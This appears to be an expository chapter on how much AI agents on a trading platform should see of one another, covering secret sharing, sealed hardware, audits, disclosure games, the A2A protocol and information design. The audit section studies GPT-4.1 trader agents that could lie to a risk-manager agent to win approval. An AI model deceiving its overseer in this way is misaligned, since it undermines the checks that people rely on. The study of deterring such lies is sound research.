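An operator that checks its own auction with zero-knowledge proofs knows every bid. In joint private computation, no single party does. Suppose three makers want to know the average price they paid for brakes without telling anyone their own prices. Each splits its price into three random parts that add up to the true figure, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others:

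| | Part for maker 1 | Part for maker 2 | Part for maker 3 | True price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker 1 | 25 | 70 | −55 | $40 |
| Maker 2 | −30 | 12 | 62 | $44 |
| Maker 3 | 81 | −60 | 27 | $48 |
| Total published | 76 | 22 | 34 | $132 |

Each maker adds up the parts it holds and publishes only the total. The three totals add up to $132, so the average is $44. Maker 1 has seen only two parts from the others, −30 and 81, which don't reveal their prices. Real systems draw the parts from a range so large that each one looks random.

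The makers have to trust one another not to collude. If makers 2 and 3 share their prices, they can subtract them from $132 and find that maker 1 paid $40. They could do this with any published average, however well the computation hid the inputs. A maker can also enter a false price, since the method hides prices but doesn't check them.

Finding the highest bid takes more work than adding, because the agents must exchange many more messages to compare numbers they can't see. Homomorphic encryption, another approach, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. *On SSI-based Private Decentralized Bidding* describes an auction that finds the winner this way and lets bidders check the calculation. Whoever holds the decryption key could read every bid, so several parties should each hold part of it. Gebele and colleagues say both methods are slow and complicated to set up, which matters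 less for a weekly brake auction than for an advertising auction that ends in a fraction of a second.

### Sealed hardware and encrypted queues

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor designed to keep its contents secret even from the computer's owner. The chip signs a report that identifies the program running inside, so agents can check that it is the agreed auction program before sending it encrypted bids.

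In the auction that Gebele and colleagues built, each bidder gets a private payment address from the sealed program and sends the amount of its bid there. After the deadline, the program checks the balances, picks the winner, and signs the payments that settle the sale on the Ethereum blockchain. Bidders can't back out or refuse to reveal their bids, because they have already sent the money. Each bidder has to act only once, and its cost doesn't grow with the number of bidders.

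However, settlement makes the bids public, along with the addresses that paid them. Until then, secrecy depends on the chip. Researchers have broken into sealed hardware by measuring its side effects and by causing faults, and have forged the signed reports. In this design, a single break-in would expose the keys that control the payments, so the attacker could steal every bidder's money as well as read the bids. The computer's owner can also turn it off.

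The same tools can hide waiting orders from traders who would buy ahead of them. In an encrypted transaction queue, a trader submits an encrypted order, and the network fixes its place in line before anyone can read it. A group of key holders then decrypts it together, too late for an attacker to get in front. But if decryption takes seven of ten key holders, any seven could secretly read the orders early. Outsiders may also learn something from an order's arrival time, length or sender.

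### Random audits

Cryptography can show that a record hasn't changed, but someone may still have to compare it with the facts. An audit does this for some of an agent's claims. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, set out when the threat of an audit is enough to prevent lying. Let *V* be what an agent gains from a successful lie, *L* the penalty if the lie is detected, and *p* the chance of detection. If a false report and an honest one cost the same to write, lying doesn't pay when

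*(1 − p)V − pL ≤ 0*, or *p ≥ V / (V + L)*

Suppose a supplier would gain $10 from an undetected lie about its stock and pay a $30 penalty for a detected one. To make lying unprofitable, the platform has to detect at least 10/40, or 25%, of lies. If an audit exposes a lie only half the time, it has to audit at least half of all reports. If the platform detects only one lie in ten, the penalty has to be at least $90.

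When the costs differ, the required detection rate is

*p ≥ (V + C_honest − C_false) / (V + L)*

where *C_honest* and *C_false* are the costs of writing an honest report and a false one. If honesty costs $2 more because the supplier has to count its stock, the platform has to detect 30% of lies. Bańka and Chudziak's published formula has the two costs the wrong way round.

They also tested audits with two agents running on GPT-4.1. A trader proposed financial positions, and a risk manager approved or rejected them. In about half the cases, the position was within the limits but so close to them that the risk manager couldn't tell this from the proposal alone. The trader either sent only the proposal or added a short explanation and claims that an audit could check, such as whether it was hedging or speculating and whether the risk was within the limit. The researchers ran 200 cases five times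 for each setting.

With the claims, the risk manager approved more than 96% of the borderline proposals at every audit rate. Without them, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited everything. At an audit rate of 30%, the two agents' combined payoff was 1.61 with the claims and 0.13 without. Fewer than 1% of approved proposals broke the limits in these tests.

Something other than the audits probably kept the trader honest, since approvals were just as high without them. In another test, the researchers set the gain from a bad approval at 2 and the penalty at 1, so the risk manager needed to detect two-thirds of lies to make lying unprofitable. It audited only 30% of proposals, yet just 0.4% of approvals were bad. That audit rate would have been too low even with the standard gain of 1 and penalty of 2, which require detecting a third of lies. GPT-4.1 may simply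 tend not to lie, or it may not have worked out that lying would increase its expected gain.

The claims also helped partly because of the experiment's design, which gave the risk manager a rule to reject borderline proposals without them. The researchers didn't test ordinary written explanations without checkable claims, so the results don't show how much the structure helped. The audits used the true facts, and each case was independent of the others. On the brake platform, by contrast, an auditor might not know for months whether a supplier had told the truth about a brake's durability.

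### When silence is bad news

If agents can prove facts easily, they may lose the option of keeping those facts private. Suppose brakes come in four equally common grades, worth $100, $80, $60 and $40 to a maker that can't tell them apart. If every supplier stays silent, the maker will pay the average, $70. Suppliers of the two best grades then do better by proving their grade. The maker realises that a silent supplier must have one of the two lower grades and offers $50, so the supplier of the $60 grade proves its grade too. Only the supplier of the $40 grade stays silent, so the maker can infer its grade without proof.

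Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described this process, called unravelling, in 1981. The maker ends up knowing every grade even though no rule forces the suppliers to disclose theirs. Making disclosure optional therefore does little to protect an agent whose rivals benefit from disclosing.

Unravelling can stop early if proof is expensive. If a certificate costs $15, the supplier of the $60 grade would keep only $45 after proving its grade, so it prefers to stay silent and take $50. Unravelling can also stop if the maker doesn't know whether a supplier can prove its grade, because an honest supplier may have no certificate to show. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews both exceptions.

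An agent's reservation price is different, because a buyer that reveals it exactly may lose its whole gain from the deal. Suppose a supplier names one price for a spare crate, and the makers who might buy it value it at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. If the supplier knows nothing about a maker's value, its best price is $50. Now suppose each maker with a value below $50 uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that fact and nothing more. The supplier's best price for this group is $25, so some makers that couldn't have bought a crate now can. Its best price for the other makers is still $50, so nobody pays more than before.

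This depends on how the supplier interprets silence. If its agent always assumes the highest value that a maker hasn't ruled out, it will charge a silent maker $100 and a maker that proves its value is below $50 about $50. No maker then gains from a deal. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds more generally that, in some equilibria, the ability to disclose leaves the informed side worse off than if it had no way to prove anything.

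### Disclosing only to agents that make a commitment

Another option, from DiGiovanni and Clifton, is to reveal a secret only to an agent that has committed to use it in an agreed way. In their example, two countries may go to war over a territory. The first thinks the second's army is probably weak, so it offers only a small share. If the second country has a strong army, it rejects the offer and they fight, although a larger share for the second country would have left both better off than a war.

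The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. If the first country doesn't know which site is weak, it won't risk attacking either, because a wrong guess would lose more than a right guess would gain. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead. Unravelling fails here because the same inspection would reveal both a fact the country wants known and one it needs to hide.

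Conditional disclosure would let the second country admit inspectors only if the first had committed to a fair split and to leaving the weak point alone. Each side submits a program that can read the other's. The program discloses its owner's secret and follows the agreement if the other program will do the same. Otherwise, it keeps the secret and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect while being punished. These outcomes include deals with no waste, though Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that such deals are impossible under the usual bargaining rules.

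These programs, like the ones that simulate each other, have a small chance of cooperating without completing their checks, which makes them slightly exploitable. If that chance is 1%, a player can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game by breaking the agreement.

A supplier's agent could use the same idea to justify a high quote. Its cost records might support the price but also name the factory that makes its brake pads, and a maker could approach that factory directly. The supplier's agent would release the records only to a maker's agent that could not use the factory's name. Where possible, a zero-knowledge proof of the total cost would be simpler, because it would not reveal the name.

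Sharing a program can reveal its owner's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only the decisions. If a copy tried to send out information that another agent had refused to disclose, the box would delete everything inside it. They say this requires transparency and commitment that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions have. Agents from different developers might also be unable to read each other's commitments, or might disagree about which of several deals is fair.

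### What the Agent2Agent protocol leaves hidden

Agents that already work together across companies usually reveal much less. Google published Agent2Agent, a common standard for communication between AI agents, in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support it. Version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August.

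The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles. Agents work from declared abilities and exchanged information, "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Each agent publishes a card with its identity, skills, address and how to log in. An agent that assigns a task to another can see the task's status, messages and results, but not, Ghumare notes, the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. An agent that asks for a list of tasks must receive only those it has permission to see, so one maker's agent shouldn't be able to look through another's orders.

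This is a sensible default for the brake platform, since a maker's agent can request a quote without exposing its reservation price or reasoning. But the agent can't tell from a card or a completed task whether the supplier really has the brakes, or whether an auctioneer really received a bid of $89. The protocol allows extensions and can carry structured data, so developers could add commitments, proofs or signed audit results to the messages while leaving the agents opaque.

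## Finding the best degree of visibility

A platform operator could try to calculate how much its agents should see. This is easy when there is only one agent, because free and accurate information can't make a rational decision maker worse off. Suppose a bicycle maker's agent has to order brakes before it knows whether sales will be high or low, and both are equally likely. A large order earns $100 if sales are high and loses $20 if they are low, while a small order earns $30 either way. Without a forecast, the agent should place the large order, which earns $40 on average. With a perfect forecast, it can choose the right order each time and earn $65 on average. If the forecast is useless, the agent can ignore it and still expect $40. In symbols,

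*E[maxₐ E(u(a, s) | o)] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a, s)]*

where *a* is the agent's action, *s* is the state, *o* is what the agent observes and *u* is its payoff. In 1965, Karl Åström showed that a lone agent making a series of decisions also earns more as it observes more, according to Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency as Delayed Observability in Multi-Agent Systems*.

This reasoning assumes that nobody else acts differently because of what the agent can see. In a group, others do react, so true information can leave everyone worse off even if every agent is rational.

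### News that arrives before a deal

Suppose a government will subsidise cycling in one of two cities, chosen by lot. The maker that sells in the chosen city will earn $100 and the other will earn nothing. Before the draw, the two makers' agents can agree that the winner will pay the loser $50. Both want this agreement if they are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. If each agent values money at its square root, its expected utility is:

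- √50 = 7.07 with the agreement
- ½√100 + ½√0 = 5 without it

If the government announces the result before the agents sign, the winner has no reason to share. Each agent's expected utility before the announcement is then 5, the same as if the agent were certain to get $25. The early announcement therefore costs each agent the equivalent of $25, even though total earnings are still $100.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, argued that risk-averse traders would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. He also gave an example in which everyone owns the same claims to corn, worth 200 units in one possible future and 80 in another. If everyone learns which future is coming, prices change but nobody gains, because they all hold the same claims. If only one trader learns it, that trader can sell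 claims that will soon be worthless, which raises its expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if it also speculates before the news spreads. The other traders bear the loss. Agents may therefore spend money to learn something that wouldn't help the group.

Early news can be worth having when agents can use it to produce more. If the makers could move stock to the chosen city, an early announcement would make up for the lost agreement once it raised the winner's earnings to $200, since half of √200 is 7.07. *The Two Faces of Information* finds the same conflict in a model of a whole economy, where public information helps people prepare for shocks but stops them from sharing risk through trade.

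The effect also depends on timing and on the agents' goals. If the agents sign an agreement before the announcement, the news does no harm. If their owners tell them to maximise average profit, they lose nothing even without one, because each expects $50 either way.

### Recommendations that only one agent sees

Private information can also help agents coordinate in ways that public information can't. Suppose two makers' agents both want the platform's only express truck. Each can claim the truck or yield. If both yield, they share it. If both claim it, the dispute delays both deliveries. The payoffs are those of a standard game called Chicken:

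| | B yields | B claims |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | A 6, B 6 | A 2, B 7 |
| A claims | A 7, B 2 | A 0, B 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent claims and the other yields. In the third, each yields two-thirds of the time and earns 14/3, or about 4.67, on average.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, shows how a mediator can do better. The platform draws one of three cards with equal probability. One card tells both agents to yield, and the other two each tell one agent to claim and the other to yield. Each agent learns only its own instruction, but knows how the draw works. It then has no reason to disobey:

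- An agent told to claim knows that the other was told to yield. Claiming earns 7 and yielding earns 6.
- An agent told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or claim. Yielding earns ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4, while claiming earns ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5.

Before the draw, each agent's expected payoff is (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium, in which every agent does best by following its recommendation if the others follow theirs.

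The scheme fails if the agents see the whole card. When both are told to yield, each would know the other had been told to yield, and would claim the truck to earn 7 instead of 6. A public signal can only help the agents choose among the Nash equilibria. Tossing a coin to decide who claims gives each agent 4.5 on average, and no public signal can give both more than 14/3.

A platform can find the best scheme by writing down these incentive conditions. For each agent *i*, each recommendation *a* and each alternative action *b*,

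*Σ p(a, c) [uᵢ(a, c) − uᵢ(b, c)] ≥ 0*

where the sum runs over the other agent's recommended actions *c*, and *p(a, c)* is the probability of that pair of recommendations. In Chicken, the fairest scheme with the highest total payoff tells both to yield half the time and uses each of the other cards a quarter of the time. Each agent then earns 5.25. But an agent told to yield earns 14/3 whether it obeys or not, so a slight misunderstanding could make it disobey. The scheme that earns 5 gives the agents a stronger reason to follow it.

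People don't always follow such recommendations. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) describes an experiment with the game of Chicken in which people followed about 75% of recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that didn't. In another experiment, people followed private recommendations to yield 75% of the time and recommendations to claim 65% of the time, even though the expected gain from obeying was the same. A platform would have to test whether its AI agents follow recommendations more reliably.

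### Designing what agents learn

Information design extends this approach to situations where the designer also knows facts that the agents don't. Bergemann and Morris's *Information Design* (2019) defines the designer as someone who chooses what information to provide but can't change the outcomes or force anyone to act. The designer commits in advance to a rule that turns the facts into messages, much as a transparency map turns a program into a belief about that program.

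The best rule is often fairly easy to calculate. A designer could replace any messages it sends with recommendations about what to do, so it needs to consider only recommendations that the agents would want to follow. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) explains that the conditions for agents to want to follow them are linear in the probabilities of the recommendations, which makes the problem a linear program, a standard type of calculation that computers handle well. Bergemann and Morris also use the method to work out what could happen under many different information structures. An operator could do the same when it doesn't know what its agents have learned outside the platform.

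The designer can also choose what agents learn about one another's past actions. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) gives an example that fits a supplier who chooses between good and cheap brake pads before a maker chooses a large or small order. The maker earns 2 from a large order of good pads, nothing from a large order of cheap pads, and 1 from any small order. The supplier earns 2 from a large order of good pads, 3 from a large order of cheap pads, and 1 from a small order of cheap pads.

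If the maker can't see the quality, the supplier makes cheap pads and the maker places a small order. If the maker can see it, the supplier makes good pads to win the large order. The platform could also award a badge. It tosses a coin and privately tells the supplier which pads to make, then awards the badge if the supplier complies. A maker that sees the badge knows that the pads have an even chance of being good. A large order is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, the same as a small one, so the maker is willing to place it. The results are:

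| What the maker sees | Supplier earns | Maker earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The quality of the pads | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only the badge | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

Full visibility is best for the maker and for the two agents together. The supplier does best with the badge, so a platform that earned its money from suppliers might choose it. The maker earns no more with the badge than with no information, even though the badge looks like transparency.

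### Telling every driver which road is clear

Road traffic shows how information that helps one agent can do harm when every agent has it. Suppose 20 local drivers have to use a town road, while 80 other drivers can use either the town road or a ring road that always takes 60 minutes. The town road takes 10 minutes plus half a minute for each driver on it, and on half of all days roadworks add 90 minutes.

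Without information, the 80 drivers all take the ring road, because the town road would take them more than 65 minutes on average. If a traffic service tells everyone when the town road is clear, drivers move there until it is no faster than the ring road. On a clear day, the journey times are:

| Who learns that the town road is clear | Time on the town road | Average for all 100 drivers |
|---|---|---|
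| None of the 80 drivers | 20 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 30 of the 80 drivers | 35 minutes | 47.5 minutes |
| All 80 drivers | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

Telling everyone triples the local drivers' journey and saves nobody any time. Telling only 30 drivers shortens the average journey, though the local drivers still lose 15 minutes. A traffic service could share the benefit by telling a different 30 drivers each day.

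Research on traffic supports both parts of this example. Dwarakanath and colleagues cite a 1991 modeling study by Arnott and colleagues, which showed that informing all drivers can leave them worse off than informing none. They also cite Das and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that partial information can make traffic more efficient. The brake platform could have the same problem if it told every maker's agent which supplier had spare capacity. If all the agents sent their orders there, that supplier would soon have the longest queue.

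### Overreacting to a public forecast

Agents can also give a public fact too much weight because they know that others have seen it. In 2002, the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin modelled this with agents that try both to be accurate and to stay close to one another. On the brake platform, for example, each maker's agent might forecast next year's demand using its own research and a forecast that the platform publishes. The maker would reward it partly for accuracy and partly for staying close to the other agents' forecasts.

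Let *α* be the precision of the public forecast and *β* the precision of each agent's own research, where higher precision means smaller errors. Let *r* be the weight that the agent puts on staying close to the others, from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, the agent gives the public forecast a weight of

*α / (α + β(1 − r))*

and gives the rest of the weight to its own research. An agent that cared only about accuracy would use *α / (α + β)*. The difference arises because the public forecast also helps an agent predict what the others will say. If that forecast is wrong, all the agents make the same mistake.

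If *r* is ¾ and *β* is 1, the results are:

| Precision of the public forecast | Weight it gets | Average squared error | Variation between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public forecast | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ⅛ | 33% | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| ½ | 67% | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.04 |

A public forecast with a precision of ⅛ should get a weight of only 11%, but the agents give it 33%, so their own forecasts become less accurate than they would be without the public forecast.

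Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model usually supports transparency. Even at *r* = ¾, the value most favourable to secrecy, making a public forecast more precise does harm only if the forecast is less than an eighth as precise as each agent's own research. A public forecast at least as precise as that research always gives better accuracy than having none. Svensson thought the harmful cases were unlikely for central banks, which usually have good information.

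The result also depends on what counts as a good outcome. In Morris and Shin's model, one agent's gain from staying close to the others is another's loss, so only accuracy matters to the group as a whole. But if makers save money by ordering the same parts, the group also benefits from less variation between them. If error and variation count equally, a forecast with a precision of ⅛ lowers their sum from 2.00 to 1.78, so it is worth publishing.

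Svensson's argument is a good reason for the platform to publish a forecast only if the forecast is accurate. Language models might overreact for another reason, since Imel and colleagues found that repetition alone can make a model give a fact more weight.

### How long to delay trade reports

When a problem is too complicated to solve with equations, researchers can let simulated agents learn under different settings and compare the results. Dwarakanath and colleagues did this for delayed trade reports in a simulated stock market. Each agent's observation at time *t* was

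*oᵢ(t) = [s_I(t), s_D(t − δ)]*

where *s_I* is the information available immediately, *s_D* is the delayed information and *δ* is the delay. The agents could see waiting orders at once, but learned the prices and volumes of completed trades only after the delay.

The simulated day ran from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. in 390 one-minute steps. Two agents learned by trial and error. One, a market maker, always had to offer both to buy and to sell, and could choose only how far its prices were from the current share price. The other, a trader, could buy, sell or do nothing. Another 24 traders followed fixed rules. The researchers trained the two learning agents separately for each delay and then tested them over 500 simulated days.

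As the delay in reports got shorter, the trader earned more and the market maker earned less. The trader could use fresh reports to decide when to trade, and it traded more often when it had them, but the market maker couldn't stop trading when the reports were bad for it. Both agents also offered better prices when reports came sooner, which narrowed the market's spread. When reports came late, the trader relied more on the waiting orders.

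The researchers measured social welfare as average profit multiplied by a measure of equality. One of their two versions equals the geometric mean of the two profits, *√(Y₁Y₂)*. For example, profits of $90 and $10 give 30, while two profits of $40 give 40 despite the lower total. In both versions, welfare was highest at a delay of 300 minutes.

The researchers present this as evidence that partial transparency can be best, but it doesn't show that five hours is the best delay for a real market. Welfare rose with the delay up to 300 minutes and was lower at 390, when the agents could no longer see any of the day's trades. They say this large change made the two agents' profits at 390 minutes depart from the trend, so the peak may depend heavily on that one extreme setting. They also didn't fit the simulation to any particular market, and five hours is far longer than the 90 seconds US dark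 pools were allowed for reporting a trade when Zhu studied them.

A larger problem is that the welfare measure counts only the two learning agents. Apart from changes in the share price, any profit those agents make comes from the other 24 traders, who pay more when the spread is wider. A long delay might therefore score well partly because the two agents take more from everyone else. Counting all 26 traders could favour a much shorter delay.

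The effect on spreads has better support. The researchers cite studies of real markets in which greater transparency narrowed the spread on US corporate bonds and reduced the variation in interest-rate swap prices by 12–19%. Those studies don't show that a long delay is best for anyone except, perhaps, the market maker.

### Choosing which agents to average together

An operator can also publish averages and choose which agents to group together. Arefizadeh, Bolouki and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Observability Approach for the Optimal Transparency Problem in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this with firms that invest in computer security. One firm's investment partly protects the firms connected to it, so each is tempted to spend less and rely on the others. In each round, firm *i* invests

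*xᵢ = max(0, bᵢ − Σ wᵢⱼ x̃ⱼ)*

where *bᵢ* is what it would invest on its own, *wᵢⱼ* is how much protection it gets from each dollar that firm *j* invests, and *x̃ⱼ* is its estimate of firm *j*'s investment. Firms see only the average for each group, so they assume that every firm in a group invests that amount.

Suppose firm A would invest $700 on its own, but invests 20 cents less for each dollar it sees firm B invest. If A sees that B invests $900, it invests $520. If the operator groups B with firm C, which invests $300, A sees only their average of $600 and invests $580. But any firm that relies on C now sees $600 instead of $300, so it invests less. Grouping B and C raises the other firms' total investment only if those firms rely more on B than on C.

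Checking every grouping quickly becomes impossible. There are 115,975 ways to group ten firms and more than 10⁴⁷ ways to group 50. Arefizadeh and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Represent each grouping as a table of weights. Two firms in a group of four have a weight of ¼, and two firms in different groups have a weight of 0.
2. Temporarily allow other weights, so that a firm can belong partly to several groups. This makes the problem convex, meaning that a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one.
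3. Treat the resulting weights as the strength of the links between firms, then use a program that finds clusters in networks to turn them into separate groups.

The goal can be to raise the firms' total payoff or to reduce free riding, the share of *bᵢ* that each firm avoids investing. When the goal was to minimize free riding among ten firms, the method found the same grouping as a complete search. It put firm 4 in a group by itself, which fully revealed that firm's investment. When the researchers required at least three firms per group to protect privacy, the method put firm 4 with firms 2 and 9, again matching the complete search. They also used the method to group 50 firms for the highest total payoff, but couldn't check every alternative.

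The two goals can conflict. Grouping B with C cuts A's free riding from 26% to 17%, but A spends more than it would if it knew the truth. Other firms gain from A's extra security at A's expense. The published average is accurate, but it reduces free riding by leading A to underestimate B.

The method also assumes that there are so many firms that each can ignore what it knows about its own investment. But the best grouping found for ten firms put firms 2 and 9 in a pair, so either could work out the other's investment from the pair's average and its own investment. A firm that did this would respond to the other's actual investment instead of the average, and the grouping might no longer be the best. The operator would also need to know how much every firm relies on every other, which its agents may have good reason to hide.

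### When agents don't behave as the model assumes

Unlike the agents in the stock-market simulation, agents on a real platform may not learn the best response to each setting. Some may keep their old habits for months after the operator changes a delay. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, small differences in the agents' instructions also determined whether hiding a rival's prices from one seller lowered prices or raised them. The best setting for one set of instructions could therefore be the wrong setting for another.

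Agents may also settle into an equilibrium other than the one the designer wants. In the delivery game, they could ignore the platform's private recommendations and let the same maker claim the truck every time. That maker would earn 7 and the other 2, and neither could gain by changing its own choice. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes the more cautious approach of judging a design by its worst equilibrium. By this standard, private recommendations don't improve the delivery game, because every equilibrium that exists without them still exists with them.

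An operator could check a calculated optimum by running its agents at several levels of visibility, with different models and instructions, and recording buyers' costs as well as sellers' profits. If the best level varies widely between tests, a level that does little harm in any test may be safer than the one with the highest average score.
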